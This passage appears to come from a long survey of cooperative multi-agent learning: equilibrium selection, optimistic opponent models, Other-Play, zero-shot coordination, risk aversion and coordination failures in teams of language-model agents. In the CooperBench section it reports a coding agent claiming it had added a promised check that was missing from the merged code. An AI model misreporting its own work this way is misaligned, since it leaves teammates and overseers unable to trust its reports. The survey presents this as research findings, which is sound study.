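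In one training run, Tian and colleagues compared each agent's model of its teammate with the teammate's real policy. At first, the −30 payoffs sharply reduced the probability of a in both. Later, each model settled on a before the teammate did. The models were inaccurate at that point, but they led each agent to play a, which made the other agent's model accurate.

Tian and colleagues also tested ROMMEO-AC on the two-quadratics game, which has a low peak at (−5, −5) and a high one at (5, 5). Agents start at (0, 0), where the slope leads them toward the low peak. ROMMEO-AC reached the high peak within 200 episodes of 25 steps. PR2 also reached it but needed many more steps, and most of the other methods reached only the low peak. Again, each agent's model of its teammate approached the optimum before the policies did. Tian and colleagues report that several competitors needed carefully tuned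 exploration noise or a separate exploration phase, and that ROMMEO-AC needed neither.

The closed form still requires some spread in the teammate's behaviour, because a teammate that has settled firmly at −5 leaves no probability near the high peak for the model to amplify. Suppose the teammate's past actions follow a bell curve around −5, and α = 1. With a standard deviation of 2, the model puts only about 4% of its probability on the region around the high peak. With a standard deviation of 3, it puts about 93% there.

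### What the convergence proof covers

Tian and colleagues prove that the repeated updates of Q in ROMMEO-Q converge in symmetric games with a single global optimum. The theorem does not cover the climbing game, which is not symmetric because the reward is 6 for (b, c) and 0 for (c, b), or the penalty game, which is symmetric but has two optima.

Neither condition seems necessary for the argument. If every Q rises by the same amount, the value of the next state rises by that amount too, and discounting shrinks the increase. Repeating the update therefore brings any two sets of values closer together in any game. But the prior is fixed in this argument, while in the algorithm it changes whenever a teammate learns. For a game with a single round, the theorem is almost trivial because Q is just the payoff table.

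Tian and colleagues caution that their theorems guarantee the best solution of the ROMMEO objective, not the optimum of the game. Reaching that optimum also depends on how the teammates learn. All their experiments use self-play, in which every agent runs the same algorithm.

The choice of prior raises a more basic problem. In the derivation, P(a₂ | o₂ = 1) describes how an optimal teammate acts. An optimal teammate in the climbing game always plays a, so the model would also put all its weight on a, and the agent would play a whatever its teammate had done before. Tian and colleagues replace this prior with observed behaviour, which may be far from optimal, so their formulas no longer assume that teammates are optimal. The remaining optimism comes from taking the agent's own success as given, since an agent that assumes it did well must conclude that its teammate probably played the matching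 action. Levine's gambler draws the same kind of conclusion about luck, but the agent's teammate may be reasoning the same way.

### PR2 and GR2

PR2, short for "probabilistic recursive reasoning", reverses the order of the two choices. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, have each agent ask how its teammate would respond to each of its own actions. The teammate model is then

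ρ(a₂ | a₁) ∝ e^Q(a₁, a₂)

and the value of an own action is log Σ e^Q(a₁, a₂), summed over the teammate's actions. In the climbing game, agent 1's values are 11.0 for a, 7.3 for b and 5.0 for c, so PR2 comes close to judging each action by its best outcome. Because both agents act at the same time, the teammate can't really respond to a₁. The formula also contains no prior based on past behaviour, so these values stay the same even if the teammate always plays b.

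Wen and colleagues prove that PR2's updates converge in self-play for symmetric games with only one equilibrium, which again excludes the climbing game. In their test on the two-quadratics game, PR2 reached (5, 5). All the competitors ended at the low peak, except for a multi-agent version of soft Q-learning that occasionally found the better one. One competitor had a separate module that learned to predict its teammate's latest behaviour, but better prediction alone did not solve the problem, because an agent that correctly expects its teammate to stay near −5 has reason to stay there too.

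The survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) places ROMMEO and PR2 in one family because they share an objective, which is for an agent to be optimal given that the others are optimal. It classes PR2 as a level-1 model and ROMMEO as a level-0 model, because a ROMMEO agent does not reason about how its teammate reasons about it.

*Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning* (Wen, Yang and Wang, 2019) adds further levels of reasoning. In its method, GR2, learning agents use level-k reasoning or its cognitive-hierarchy version. The paper restates the objective of Tian and colleagues and says that, in cooperative games, the agent believes others will act in its interest, though this does not mean it can control them.

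More levels don't obviously help in the climbing game. With the true payoffs and a random level 0, GR2's formula for the level-k policy gives action a a probability of only about one third at each of the first three levels. Each level mixes replies to the level below, and action a is nearly always the reply to itself, so its probability hardly changes. This calculation leaves out that the agents also adjust their policies towards higher values during training. The paper did not test GR2 on the climbing game.

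It did test a stag hunt in which both hunters get 4 if they hunt the stag together and 2 if they both hunt hares. If only one hunts hares, that hunter gets 3 and the other gets 1. GR2 and PR2 reached the stag equilibrium, and most competitors did not. Because the hunters' payoffs can differ, a hunter can no longer assume that the partner acts in the hunter's interest. By PR2's formula, a hunter who goes for hares expects the partner to choose the stag 73% of the time, although the partner would do better with hares. This mistaken forecast does no harm here because it doesn't change which action looks best, but it could in other games.

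Ying Wen and Jun Wang are among the authors of all three methods, so the favourable comparisons come from one overlapping group of researchers.

### Later work on inference in teams

Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Variational Stochastic Games*, object that earlier work did not show how the solution of the inference problem relates to an equilibrium of the game. In their method, each agent maximises the probability of its own optimality given the others' actual policies, without assuming that those policies are optimal, and each agent may have a different reward. Their lower bound is again expected reward plus entropy minus a divergence, but the divergence is now from the others' actual policies. For a shared reward, this is nearly the objective that Tian and colleagues optimise in practice, without the label "given optimality".

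Zhao and Zhang prove that the solution is an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than T log |A| by changing its policy, where T is the number of steps and |A| is the largest number of actions any agent has. With three actions, this bound is about 1.1 per step. That is too loose to help in the climbing game, because each move along the best-reply path from (c, c) through (b, c) to (b, b) raises the reward by only 1, so all three joint actions satisfy the bound, as does the optimum. The proof also measures rewards under the agent's model of the others, so how well the bound holds in real play depends on how accurate that model is.

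Another approach lets agents communicate. In *Control as Probabilistic Inference as an Emergent Communication Mechanism* (2023), two agents each have an optimality variable, and a third variable covers the optimality of their joint situation, which a shared message represents. The agents alternate between inferring the message and inferring their own planned states, with all three optimality variables set to 1. Neither agent has to guess the other's plan from past behaviour alone, but both must take part in the exchange.

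*Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives every agent in a larger team its own optimality variable. The variable's probability depends on a local reward that involves only the states and actions of certain agents. According to the paper, most work on control as inference still concerns single agents, and its model is meant as a basis for future extensions to teams.

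### Teammates that learn differently

Self-play suits these methods because every agent biases its expectations in the same direction. Wen and colleagues also paired PR2 with four other learners in the two-quadratics game, and no pair reached the high peak. With two partners that take other agents into account, the pair settled at (−5, −5). With the other two, an independent learner and multi-agent soft Q-learning, the pair did not settle even at that point.

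GR2's designers criticise methods that can only deal with partners who play optimally, and built GR2 to allow for less capable ones. They tested it in a navigation task where two agents earn more reward the closer they get to landmarks and lose reward if they collide. GR2 did well both in self-play and with ten other kinds of partner, but every method tested, including GR2, scored higher in self-play. The designers attribute this difference to more accurate models of the partner in self-play.

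ROMMEO's prior gives it some protection against a teammate that never starts playing optimally, but this protection can be slow to take effect. Suppose agent 1 knows the payoffs of the climbing game, and its teammate plays each action equally often for 100 rounds and then always plays b. If the buffer keeps every round, agent 1 continues to play a at least half the time for about 1,770 more rounds, and loses 30 each time it plays a. A buffer that drops old rounds would shorten this period, but it would also more quickly erase the few examples of a that the model needs for the team to leave (b, b).

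## Equally good optima and unfamiliar partners

An agent that assumes its teammate will play its part in an optimum still needs to know which optimum. In the penalty game with k = −100, (a, a) and (c, c) both give a reward of 10. If each agent picks a or c at random, they match half the time and average (10 − 100)/2 = −45 a round, which is worse than the 2 they would get by both playing b.

ROMMEO, the objective that takes the teammate's optimality as given, does not by itself break the tie between a and c. Their columns in the matrix contain the same payoffs, so the formula for the teammate model scales both probabilities by the same factor and leaves their ratio as it was in the teammate's past play. An agent that knows the payoffs therefore copies its teammate. If each has so far played a 60% of the time and c 40%, both continue to do so and average −42.8. The tie breaks more easily while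 the agents are still learning the payoffs. If the learned value of (a, a) has reached 5 and all other values are still 0, the model multiplies the odds of a against c by about 50.

Fulda and Ventura, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, treat the choice between several optima as a separate cause of failure. They prove that cooperative Q-learners reach an optimum if three conditions hold: each agent learns a best reply, no inferior action looks better to an agent than its part in the optimum, and there is only one optimum. Eliminating relative overgeneralization satisfies only the second condition.

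### Breaking the tie

The simplest remedy is a convention. Boutilier's 1996 paper on multiagent planning proposes a lexicographic rule. The designer numbers the agents and their actions. Agent 1 takes its lowest-numbered action that belongs to an optimum, agent 2 takes its lowest-numbered action that belongs to an optimum containing agent 1's choice, and so on. Each agent can work out the whole sequence alone, and in the penalty game they arrive at (a, a).

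The rule requires a common numbering and agents that all recognise the tie. Suppose agent 1 has learned values of 10.01 for (a, a) and 9.99 for (c, c), and agent 2 has learned the reverse. Neither finds a tie, so agent 1 plays a and agent 2 plays c. Agents with learned values should therefore treat small differences as ties.

Lauer and Riedmiller's distributed Q-learners don't need numbering, because each keeps its current action until another action has a strictly higher value. In a one-state game with fixed rewards, an agent's highest value is the best reward the team has received so far. This is the same for both agents, so they change their policies in the same rounds. If the team first earns 10 with (a, a), both switch to a at the same time. If it later earns 10 with (c, c), neither switches, because the reward is no higher than before.

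Fulda and Ventura's own algorithm, incremental policy learning, settles on one of the equally good optima by chance. Each agent learns a value for every joint action. Whenever the reward reaches the highest of these values, the agent shifts its probabilities slightly towards the action it has just taken. Suppose both agents play a 60% of the time and c 40%. When their actions match, they match on a 69% of the time, so both agents shift towards a until they play it nearly always.

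Agents can also pick at random among the optimal actions until they match, and then repeat that match. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm of Boutilier's that works this way. The value of a situation then depends on whether the agents have already matched in it, so Boutilier, in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, adds the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the environment when computing values.

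For example, suppose a team repeatedly chooses between a safe task that gives a reward of 7 and a task that gives 10 if the agents match and −100 if they don't. Once they have matched, the second task is better. Until then, each attempt fails half the time, and trying is worthwhile only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.97. A planner that ignored the mechanism would assign the same value to the situations before and after the first match, and would be wrong about at least one of them.

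Agents can also break the tie by announcing a choice, since teammates with a common payoff have no reason to lie about it. They still need a rule for who speaks first, because if two agents announce different choices at the same time, they are back to the same tie.

With shared randomness, both agents see the same coin flip and can always match by playing a on heads and c on tails, but a fixed convention would earn just as much. Shared randomness helps when the team must also be unpredictable. In an example from *A Cordial Sync* (2020), two agents play rock-paper-scissors as a team against an adversary and must make the same move. Their best joint policy is to play each of the three matching pairs a third of the time. Agents that choose their moves independently cannot do this. If they always match, the adversary can predict them, and if each picks uniformly at random, they match only a third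 of the time.

### Choosing in sequence

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study this limit in the XOR game, in which two agents get 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise. Its optima are (1, 2) and (2, 1). Two agents with independent policies choose action 1 with probabilities p and q. They can reach either optimum, but to mix the two, p and q must both lie strictly between 0 and 1. The agents then also play (1, 1), which earns 0, with probability pq > 0.

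Agents that share one policy and receive no input that tells them apart cannot reach even one optimum. When both choose action 1 with probability p, they choose different actions with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Fu and colleagues address this by giving each agent its own policy, or its own identifying number as an input. On a StarCraft map with five units against six, adding the number raised the median win rate from 35.3% to 89.1%.

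The agents can represent the mixture by choosing in sequence. Agent 1 draws its action from π(a₁), and agent 2 draws from π(a₂ | a₁) after seeing the first choice. In a test on a larger version of the game, four agents with four actions each got a reward of 1 only if all chose differently. Of the 256 joint actions, 24 succeed. Sequential policies learned all 24, while independent policies always settled on one.

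Every agent must broadcast its action before the next one chooses, so the agents no longer act independently. Fu and colleagues also found that sequential policies learn more slowly, particularly in large teams. One optimum is enough to maximize reward, but a policy that contains all of them is more useful if the agent may later have to adapt to a partner's choice.

### Partners who did not train together

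All of these remedies assume that one designer controls the team or that its members have a history together. In zero-shot coordination, separately trained agents have to cooperate the first time they meet. Researchers usually test this by cross-play, in which they train several teams with the same algorithm but different random seeds and then pair agents from different teams. Self-play scores, by contrast, come from agents that trained together.

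*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two agents that have not trained together each pull one of ten levers. They earn a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained in self-play learns to pull one of the nine, but a partner trained separately in the same way picks the same lever only one time in nine, so their average reward is 0.11. If both instead pull the tenth lever, the only one with a different reward, they get 0.9.

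Their algorithm, Other-Play, finds that lever by means of the game's symmetries, which are relabellings φ of states, observations and actions that leave the game unchanged. Swapping two levers that pay 1 is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the return of two policies together. Other-Play maximises

E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

with φ drawn uniformly from the symmetries. In practice, each agent receives a differently relabelled copy of the game in every training episode. A policy that depends on an arbitrary label then fails during training, when the agent can still change it.

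In the penalty game with k = −100, swapping a and c for both agents is a symmetry. An Other-Play agent that chose a would face a partner that plays a and c equally often, and would average −45, so it chooses b and gets 2. This is sensible for strangers, but teammates who could agree beforehand on a or c would get 10, so choosing b would lose them 8 a round. The climbing game has no symmetries, so there Other-Play is the same as self-play and does nothing to prevent relative overgeneralization.

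Hu and colleagues' main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give hints about colour or number and try to build five coloured stacks in order, for at most 25 points. Permuting the colours is a symmetry of the game. The base algorithm was SAD, then a leading self-play method for Hanabi. Some versions also trained the agent on an auxiliary task, predicting whether each of its own cards was playable.

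| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The methods perform almost equally well in self-play but very differently in cross-play. The auxiliary task alone helped more than Other-Play alone, although the task has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards. Permuting the colours leaves some secret conventions intact. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are labelled.

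Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. On the same decks, the Other-Play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons and worse in three. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that with three players, Other-Play agents again lost much of their score with unfamiliar partners, scoring 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play.

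### When Other-Play has ties of its own

Hu and colleagues argued that Other-Play is the best algorithm that strangers without common labels could agree on. Their proof assumes that Other-Play's objective has a single best policy. Treutlein and colleagues show that this assumption can fail. They define a label-free coordination game, in which each designer trains a team on a randomly relabelled copy of the same problem. A new team made up of one agent from each of these teams then plays together.

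Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. A match earns 1, a mismatch loses 1, and each agent sees the other's first choice before the second round. Without labels, the agents can only guess in round one. If they match, they can match again equally well by both repeating their lever or both switching. Either policy earns an average total of 0.5 over the two rounds, the most that Other-Play can achieve. But if one agent's policy is to repeat and the other's is to switch, they always mismatch in round two after matching in round one, and their average total is −0.5. Treutlein and colleagues trained many agents with Other-Play and found both policies about equally often. They suggest that the drop of more than eight points in Hanabi may likewise come from the objective rather than from imperfect training.

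Treutlein and colleagues also fix the algorithm. Each designer trains several Other-Play policies, scores them with an agreed function that ignores labels, and keeps the highest-scoring one. They prove that this is optimal in the label-free game. In their experiments, they used a neural network with random weights as the function, and agents that chose among up to 32 policies came close to the best possible cross-play score.

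They consider this solution unsatisfactory because agreeing on a random network is as arbitrary as agreeing on a lever. They propose letting designers agree only on high-level ideas, not on seeds, parameters or code. This restriction suits the purpose better but is hard to make precise, since no clear line separates an idea from a detail.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether such details matter. They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, a cooperative memory card game, varying the network type, the learning-rate schedule and similar choices. They left out the half that played too poorly even with their own partners. Among the remaining eleven, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together and agents from different versions 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. Ordinary cross-play between seeds therefore seems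 a fair substitute for cross-play between programs. But the test covered only one game, and a single team wrote every version, so its members may have resolved ambiguities in the algorithm more similarly than rival companies would.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Agents can score poorly in cross-play because strangers lead them into situations they have never seen, even when their conventions don't clash. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found that this was the main reason agents failed with strangers in Overcooked. When training episodes started from situations collected in cross-play, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores fell from 61 points to 8 in one kitchen and from 104 to 44 in another. The agents still trained only with their own partners, so they could not have learned the strangers' conventions.

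Gessler and colleagues therefore designed kitchens in which the agents have to communicate. In the "grounded" kitchens, one agent sees the recipe and can show it to the other by pressing a button, which incurs a penalty. The "test-time" kitchens have no button, but both agents learn whether a delivery was correct and can use that feedback to develop a code. In the "demo" kitchens, an agent must infer the recipe from what its partner puts into the pot. The researchers concluded that no existing method succeeded and that the test-time kitchens needed new algorithms.

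*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, November 2026) overturned this verdict without a new learning algorithm. The researchers gave a language model programming tools and two hours to write a program that would cooperate with independently written partners. The model could test its program only with copies of itself. The table gives self-play and cross-play scores in the simple version of each kitchen. Fictitious co-play, one of the older methods, trains an agent as a best reply to a varied population of self-play agents.

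| Method | Grounded | Test-time | Demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Other-Play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 138 / 137 | 161 / 155 | 198 / 191 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 / 134 | 174 / 172 | 200 / 196 |

The programs score almost as well with unfamiliar partners as they do in self-play. In the grounded kitchen, their self-play scores are lower than those of agents trained by self-play, as expected if using the button lowers the programs' score while the self-play agents invent a code with no penalty. In the test-time kitchen, where a fixed convention cannot work, the programs signal a code, detect when the partner departs from it and form a new one.

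The instruction to prepare for unfamiliar partners was essential to this result, which general ability alone does not explain. When Chirra and colleagues asked models only for the highest self-play score, the more capable models produced programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores.

Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that models also learn from overlapping text, which may give them common ideas about what is natural, much like the focal points that people use. But GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the benchmark's kitchens, and programs written by models from different companies worked well together, including in two newly designed kitchens. Memorised solutions are therefore an unlikely explanation, though shared intuitions may still help.

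In Hanabi, agents can play well with others trained by the same method and still play badly with outsiders. Agents trained by reinforcement learning with strong rewards for unpredictability scored 24.43 in cross-play among themselves, but only 4.41 with a program that follows conventions popular among human players. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 19.50 among themselves and 14.87 with that program, but giving the model a written description of the conventions raised the second score to 20.25. The best score with the convention-following program, 21.97, came from a neural network that trained in self-play while imitating a program written by GPT-6 Astra.

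### Partners who make mistakes

A partner may aim for the right optimum and still miss it sometimes. Suppose the teammate in the climbing game plays a except with probability e, when it plays b or c equally often. Agent 1's actions then earn on average

a: 11(1 − e) − 30(e/2) = 11 − 26e

b: −30(1 − e) + 7(e/2) + 6(e/2) = −30 + 36.5e

c: 5(e/2) = 2.5e

Action a is better than c when 28.5e < 11, which means e is below about 0.39. Action b becomes better than a only when e is above about 0.66, so c is the safer action to switch to.

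Agent 1's limit changes with the kind of mistake:

| Game | Errors all on b | Errors split evenly | Errors all on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing game | 27% | 39% | 69% |
| Penalty game, k = −100 | 83% | 16% | 9% |

In the climbing game, a partner that errs a quarter of the time is still reliable enough to justify aiming for the optimum, whichever mistakes it makes, but in the penalty game, b is the better choice if the partner plays c by mistake one time in ten.

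In a single round, an agent that doesn't know e can choose its action using only the expected value of e, because each action's expected reward is linear in e. If the partner is equally likely to err 10% or 60% of the time, agent 1 in the climbing game should act as if e were 35% and play a. In repeated play, it should also consider what it can learn about the partner.

### Strategic risk aversion

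Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, argue that agents should be more cautious than such averages imply. Their agent prepares for a partner that behaves somewhat worse than expected. If q is the partner's expected behaviour and U the agent's payoff, the agent values an action at

V = the minimum over p of Σ p(x) U(x) + (1/τ) KL(p ‖ q)

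An imaginary adversary replaces q with the less helpful behaviour p, but incurs a penalty for moving away from q. The larger τ is, the smaller the penalty. Solving for p gives V = −(1/τ) log E[e^(−τU)], which is the formula for risk-seeking optimism with the sign of τ reversed.

Suppose the partner in the climbing game plays a 90% of the time and b and c 5% each. Agent 1 then values its actions as follows:

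| τ | a | c |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (average) | 8.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | −3.0 | 0.20 |

Just above τ = 0.08, the agent switches from a, which averages 8.4, to c, which averages 0.25. It is then planning for a partner that plays b about 57% of the time instead of 5%. Whether the switch is prudent or wasteful depends on how wrong the agent's estimate of its partner could be.

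Qu and colleagues' algorithm, SRPO, trains every agent alongside an adversary that takes its partner's place. The adversary tries to lower the agent's payoff while staying close to the real partner's current policy. Qu and colleagues compared SRPO mainly with IPPO, a standard method in which each agent adjusts its own policy independently. In all 30 runs of their cooking task, IPPO produced a team in which one agent did the work and the other avoided moving. Two idle agents from different runs achieved little when paired. SRPO's agents both worked, earned more reward and did about as well with unfamiliar partners as with their own. In a warehouse task, robots trained with SRPO in groups of four also performed better in groups of ten.

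They also trained pairs of small language models to debate school mathematics problems. In all six pairings of different-sized models that had not trained together, both models ended with the right answer more often after SRPO. The smallest gain was 1.7 percentage points and the largest was 13.8, from 71.0% to 84.8%. The confidence intervals cover only repeated evaluations, so they do not show how much the gains would vary between training runs.

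Qu and colleagues' theory covers games where agents share a reward but also incur private penalties, such as for effort. An agent can then gain by leaving the work to its partner, which is impossible in a common-payoff game. One theorem states that sufficiently risk-averse agents cannot settle into very unequal effort. Another states that, in a class of games with continuous actions, the shared reward rises with risk aversion. In their example, two robots push an object towards a target, and each saves effort by pushing less than its share. Without risk aversion, they push it only two thirds of the way. Risk aversion makes each robot push harder, which brings the object closer to the target.

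In these tasks, preparing for an unhelpful partner means doing more of the work, some of which an agent can do alone. In the climbing game, agent 1 cannot earn 11 without agent 2, so preparing for an unhelpful partner means playing c. Qu and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence for caution when an agent can make up for its partner by working harder, but much weaker evidence when success requires both agents to act together.

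Optimistic learning rules are designed for teammates whose mistakes come from exploration and will fade. With a teammate that still plays uniformly at random, risk aversion with τ = 0.05 lowers agent 1's value for a from −6.3 to −14.1, whereas risk-seeking raises it. Caution during joint learning therefore makes relative overgeneralization worse. After deployment, the partner may never improve, and an agent that keeps ignoring the partner's mistakes will keep losing reward because of them. Agents could learn optimistically and then, once training ends, choose actions based on their partner's measured error rate.

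Caution does not break ties between optima either. If an agent's training partner in the penalty game always plays a, the adversary cannot switch the partner to c without incurring an infinite penalty, so the agent is unprepared for a new partner who learned c. If the training partner instead plays b and c 1% of the time each, an agent with τ = 0.05 already values a at about −15 and prefers b, which Other-Play also picks.

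## Coordination failures in teams of language-model agents

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, increasingly work in teams. For example, one agent writes code while another tests it, or a managing agent divides a task among several others. These teammates usually share a goal and can send each other messages. Most never trained together, but they learned from much of the same text and are often copies of one model.

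Only some failures in teams of language-model agents are failures of equilibrium selection, in which agents follow different workable plans or get stuck with an inferior one. An agent can also make mistakes in carrying out its part of a plan that the whole team has agreed on. The result can look just like miscoordination, even though the agents had no trouble choosing between equilibria.

### Matching and differing without messages

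In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name twelve things, such as a city, a colour and a positive number. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one condition, any valid answer would do. In another, a pair earned a reward only if their answers matched, and in the third, only if their answers differed. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

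| Players | Any answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

When players are rewarded for making the same choice, they need a convention for which choice to make. Copies of the same model find one far more often than people do. Different models fail nearly half the time because their conventions clash, as also happens in cross-play, where separately trained agents are paired.

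The models changed their answers when rewarded for matching, rather than just repeating their favourites. The share of 1s among the numbers they gave rose from 5.8% when any answer would do to 78.8% when matching was rewarded. But three models, including Claude Sonnet 4, matched their own copies less often with the reward. This may be partly because the instruction to think thoroughly appeared only in the rewarded condition. When Ballestero and colleagues added it to the any-answer condition, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%.

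Copies of a model do badly when they have to give different answers, just as agents with a shared policy do in the XOR game. Two players who each pick at random from a hundred answers would differ 99% of the time. Gemma 3, a Google model, gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time, although both lost the reward when they matched. The models could do better, since copies agreed 12% of the time when the researchers had them list up to a hundred answers and then draw one at random. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy lowered agreement by only two percentage points.

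*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes the same difficulty in groups of nine agents. Each agent sends a request to service A or service B, or waits. The group completes all eight possible jobs if at least six agents choose A and at least two choose B. There are 372 ways to do this, all equally good. If the agents choose independently and all use the same probabilities, they can average at most 7.40 jobs.

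Groups left capacity unused with all five models in the experiment. They left less unused when each agent received a different number. With Sol and Gemini, groups whose members all received the same number did markedly worse than groups whose members received different numbers, even though agents in both chose each service about as often overall. Different numbers helped because they gave identical agents a reason to act differently, although they contained no information about the services.

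### Focal points of models and people

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models the matching questions that Bardsley and colleagues had used in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured coordination as the chance that two players choose the same option, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. On the Nottingham questions, people coordinated better than a mixed pool of Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models. But Llama models matched with each other scored 2.50, compared with 2.18 for people, so part of the mixed pool's lower score came from matching models from different families.

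Asking the models to choose as if they were people from the relevant city raised the pool's score to at least the human level. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list, which was a poor convention because the researchers had shuffled the list.

Models can score well at matching each other without matching people. One question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match each other mostly chose Florida. When Aharon and colleagues told models to prefer the option most unlike the others, the models mostly chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. The models scored 2.86 and people 2.88, but a person and a model would seldom have matched.

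Only the bargaining game paired models with real people's recorded choices, and in that game the two players can earn different amounts. People averaged 32.0 points with GPT-oss-120B and 18.8 with the smaller GPT-oss-20B, while each model earned about 28.5. The larger model was the better partner, but this result does not show how well it would coordinate with people when both players receive the same payoff.

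### Choosing the better of two equilibria

Ballestero and colleagues' matching game has no inferior equilibrium in which players could get stuck. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) tested four open models on all 144 games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Eighteen of these games have two equilibria, but only two of those eighteen resemble Hi-Lo in that both players rank every outcome the same way.

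Pairs of GPT-OSS agents coordinated in 44–56% of pairings in the eighteen games, about as often as people (47–53%). Like people, they leaned towards the equilibrium that was better for both. Llama 3.1 and two versions of Qwen2.5 coordinated in only 17–33% of pairings. If reaching either equilibrium counts as coordination, two players who chose by tossing coins would coordinate 50% of the time.

These three models mostly chose the action that does best against a partner who picks at random, like a level-1 player in level-k theory. Ferraz and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers could predict which action the payoffs favoured for the model, but not for the other player. This is consistent with a player that takes little account of its partner's incentives, although the activity may still contain information that the classifiers missed.

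Such a player chooses correctly in Hi-Lo but chooses c in the climbing game, where its wrong expectation about the teammate would cause a genuine failure of equilibrium selection. But Ferraz and colleagues' catalogue has no three-action games, and their four models all date from 2025 or earlier.

### Coding agents in pairs

On real tasks, coordination failures are harder to separate from ordinary mistakes. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six experts examine how seven multi-agent systems handled more than 200 tasks. The study identified fourteen kinds of failure in system design, interaction between agents or the checking of results. Several of these, such as repeating a finished step or reasoning towards one action and then taking another, reflect a lack of individual skill, since an agent working alone could fail in the same way.

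Lists of failure types also depend on how the team works. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that some of the types Cemri and colleagues found, including repeated steps, don't arise when each agent keeps a separate context. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows a failure to have several labels, because causes can interact.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) controlled for individual skill by comparing pairs of agents with one agent doing both jobs. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents add different features to separate copies of the same open-source program and can exchange messages. The researchers confirmed beforehand that the features can work together. A pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features, so the agents in effect share one reward, although each sees only its own assignment.

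Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable because each additional agent can fail. But if agents failed independently, success would have fallen only to 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The rest of the decline probably comes from coordination failures.

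Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures and assigned each a main cause. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. The partner had a wrong expectation about its teammate, but unlike the uncertain players in Hi-Lo, it already had the information it needed to choose a best reply and failed to use it.

In another 32%, agents broke commitments. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported doing so, but the check was missing from the merged code. The agents had settled on a plan and one failed to carry out its part, so this was not a failure of equilibrium selection, although it looks like one.

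The remaining 26% were breakdowns in communication, some of them genuine. In one case an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer, and both continued with possibly incompatible assumptions. If either approach would have worked as long as both agents used it, they faced a tie between two optima and had no convention to break it.

These success rates may understate what current models can do. The newer models that Chirra and colleagues tested wrote programs that cooperated with unfamiliar partners almost as well as with themselves, though the tests used games, not a shared codebase.

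### Checks that each agent leaves to others

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, using five Claude models from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program can meet both goals on the 100 test patients. Since 28 of them have sepsis, catching 95% means treating at least 27, and treating 27 at $4,000 each while discharging the others at $500 each already costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

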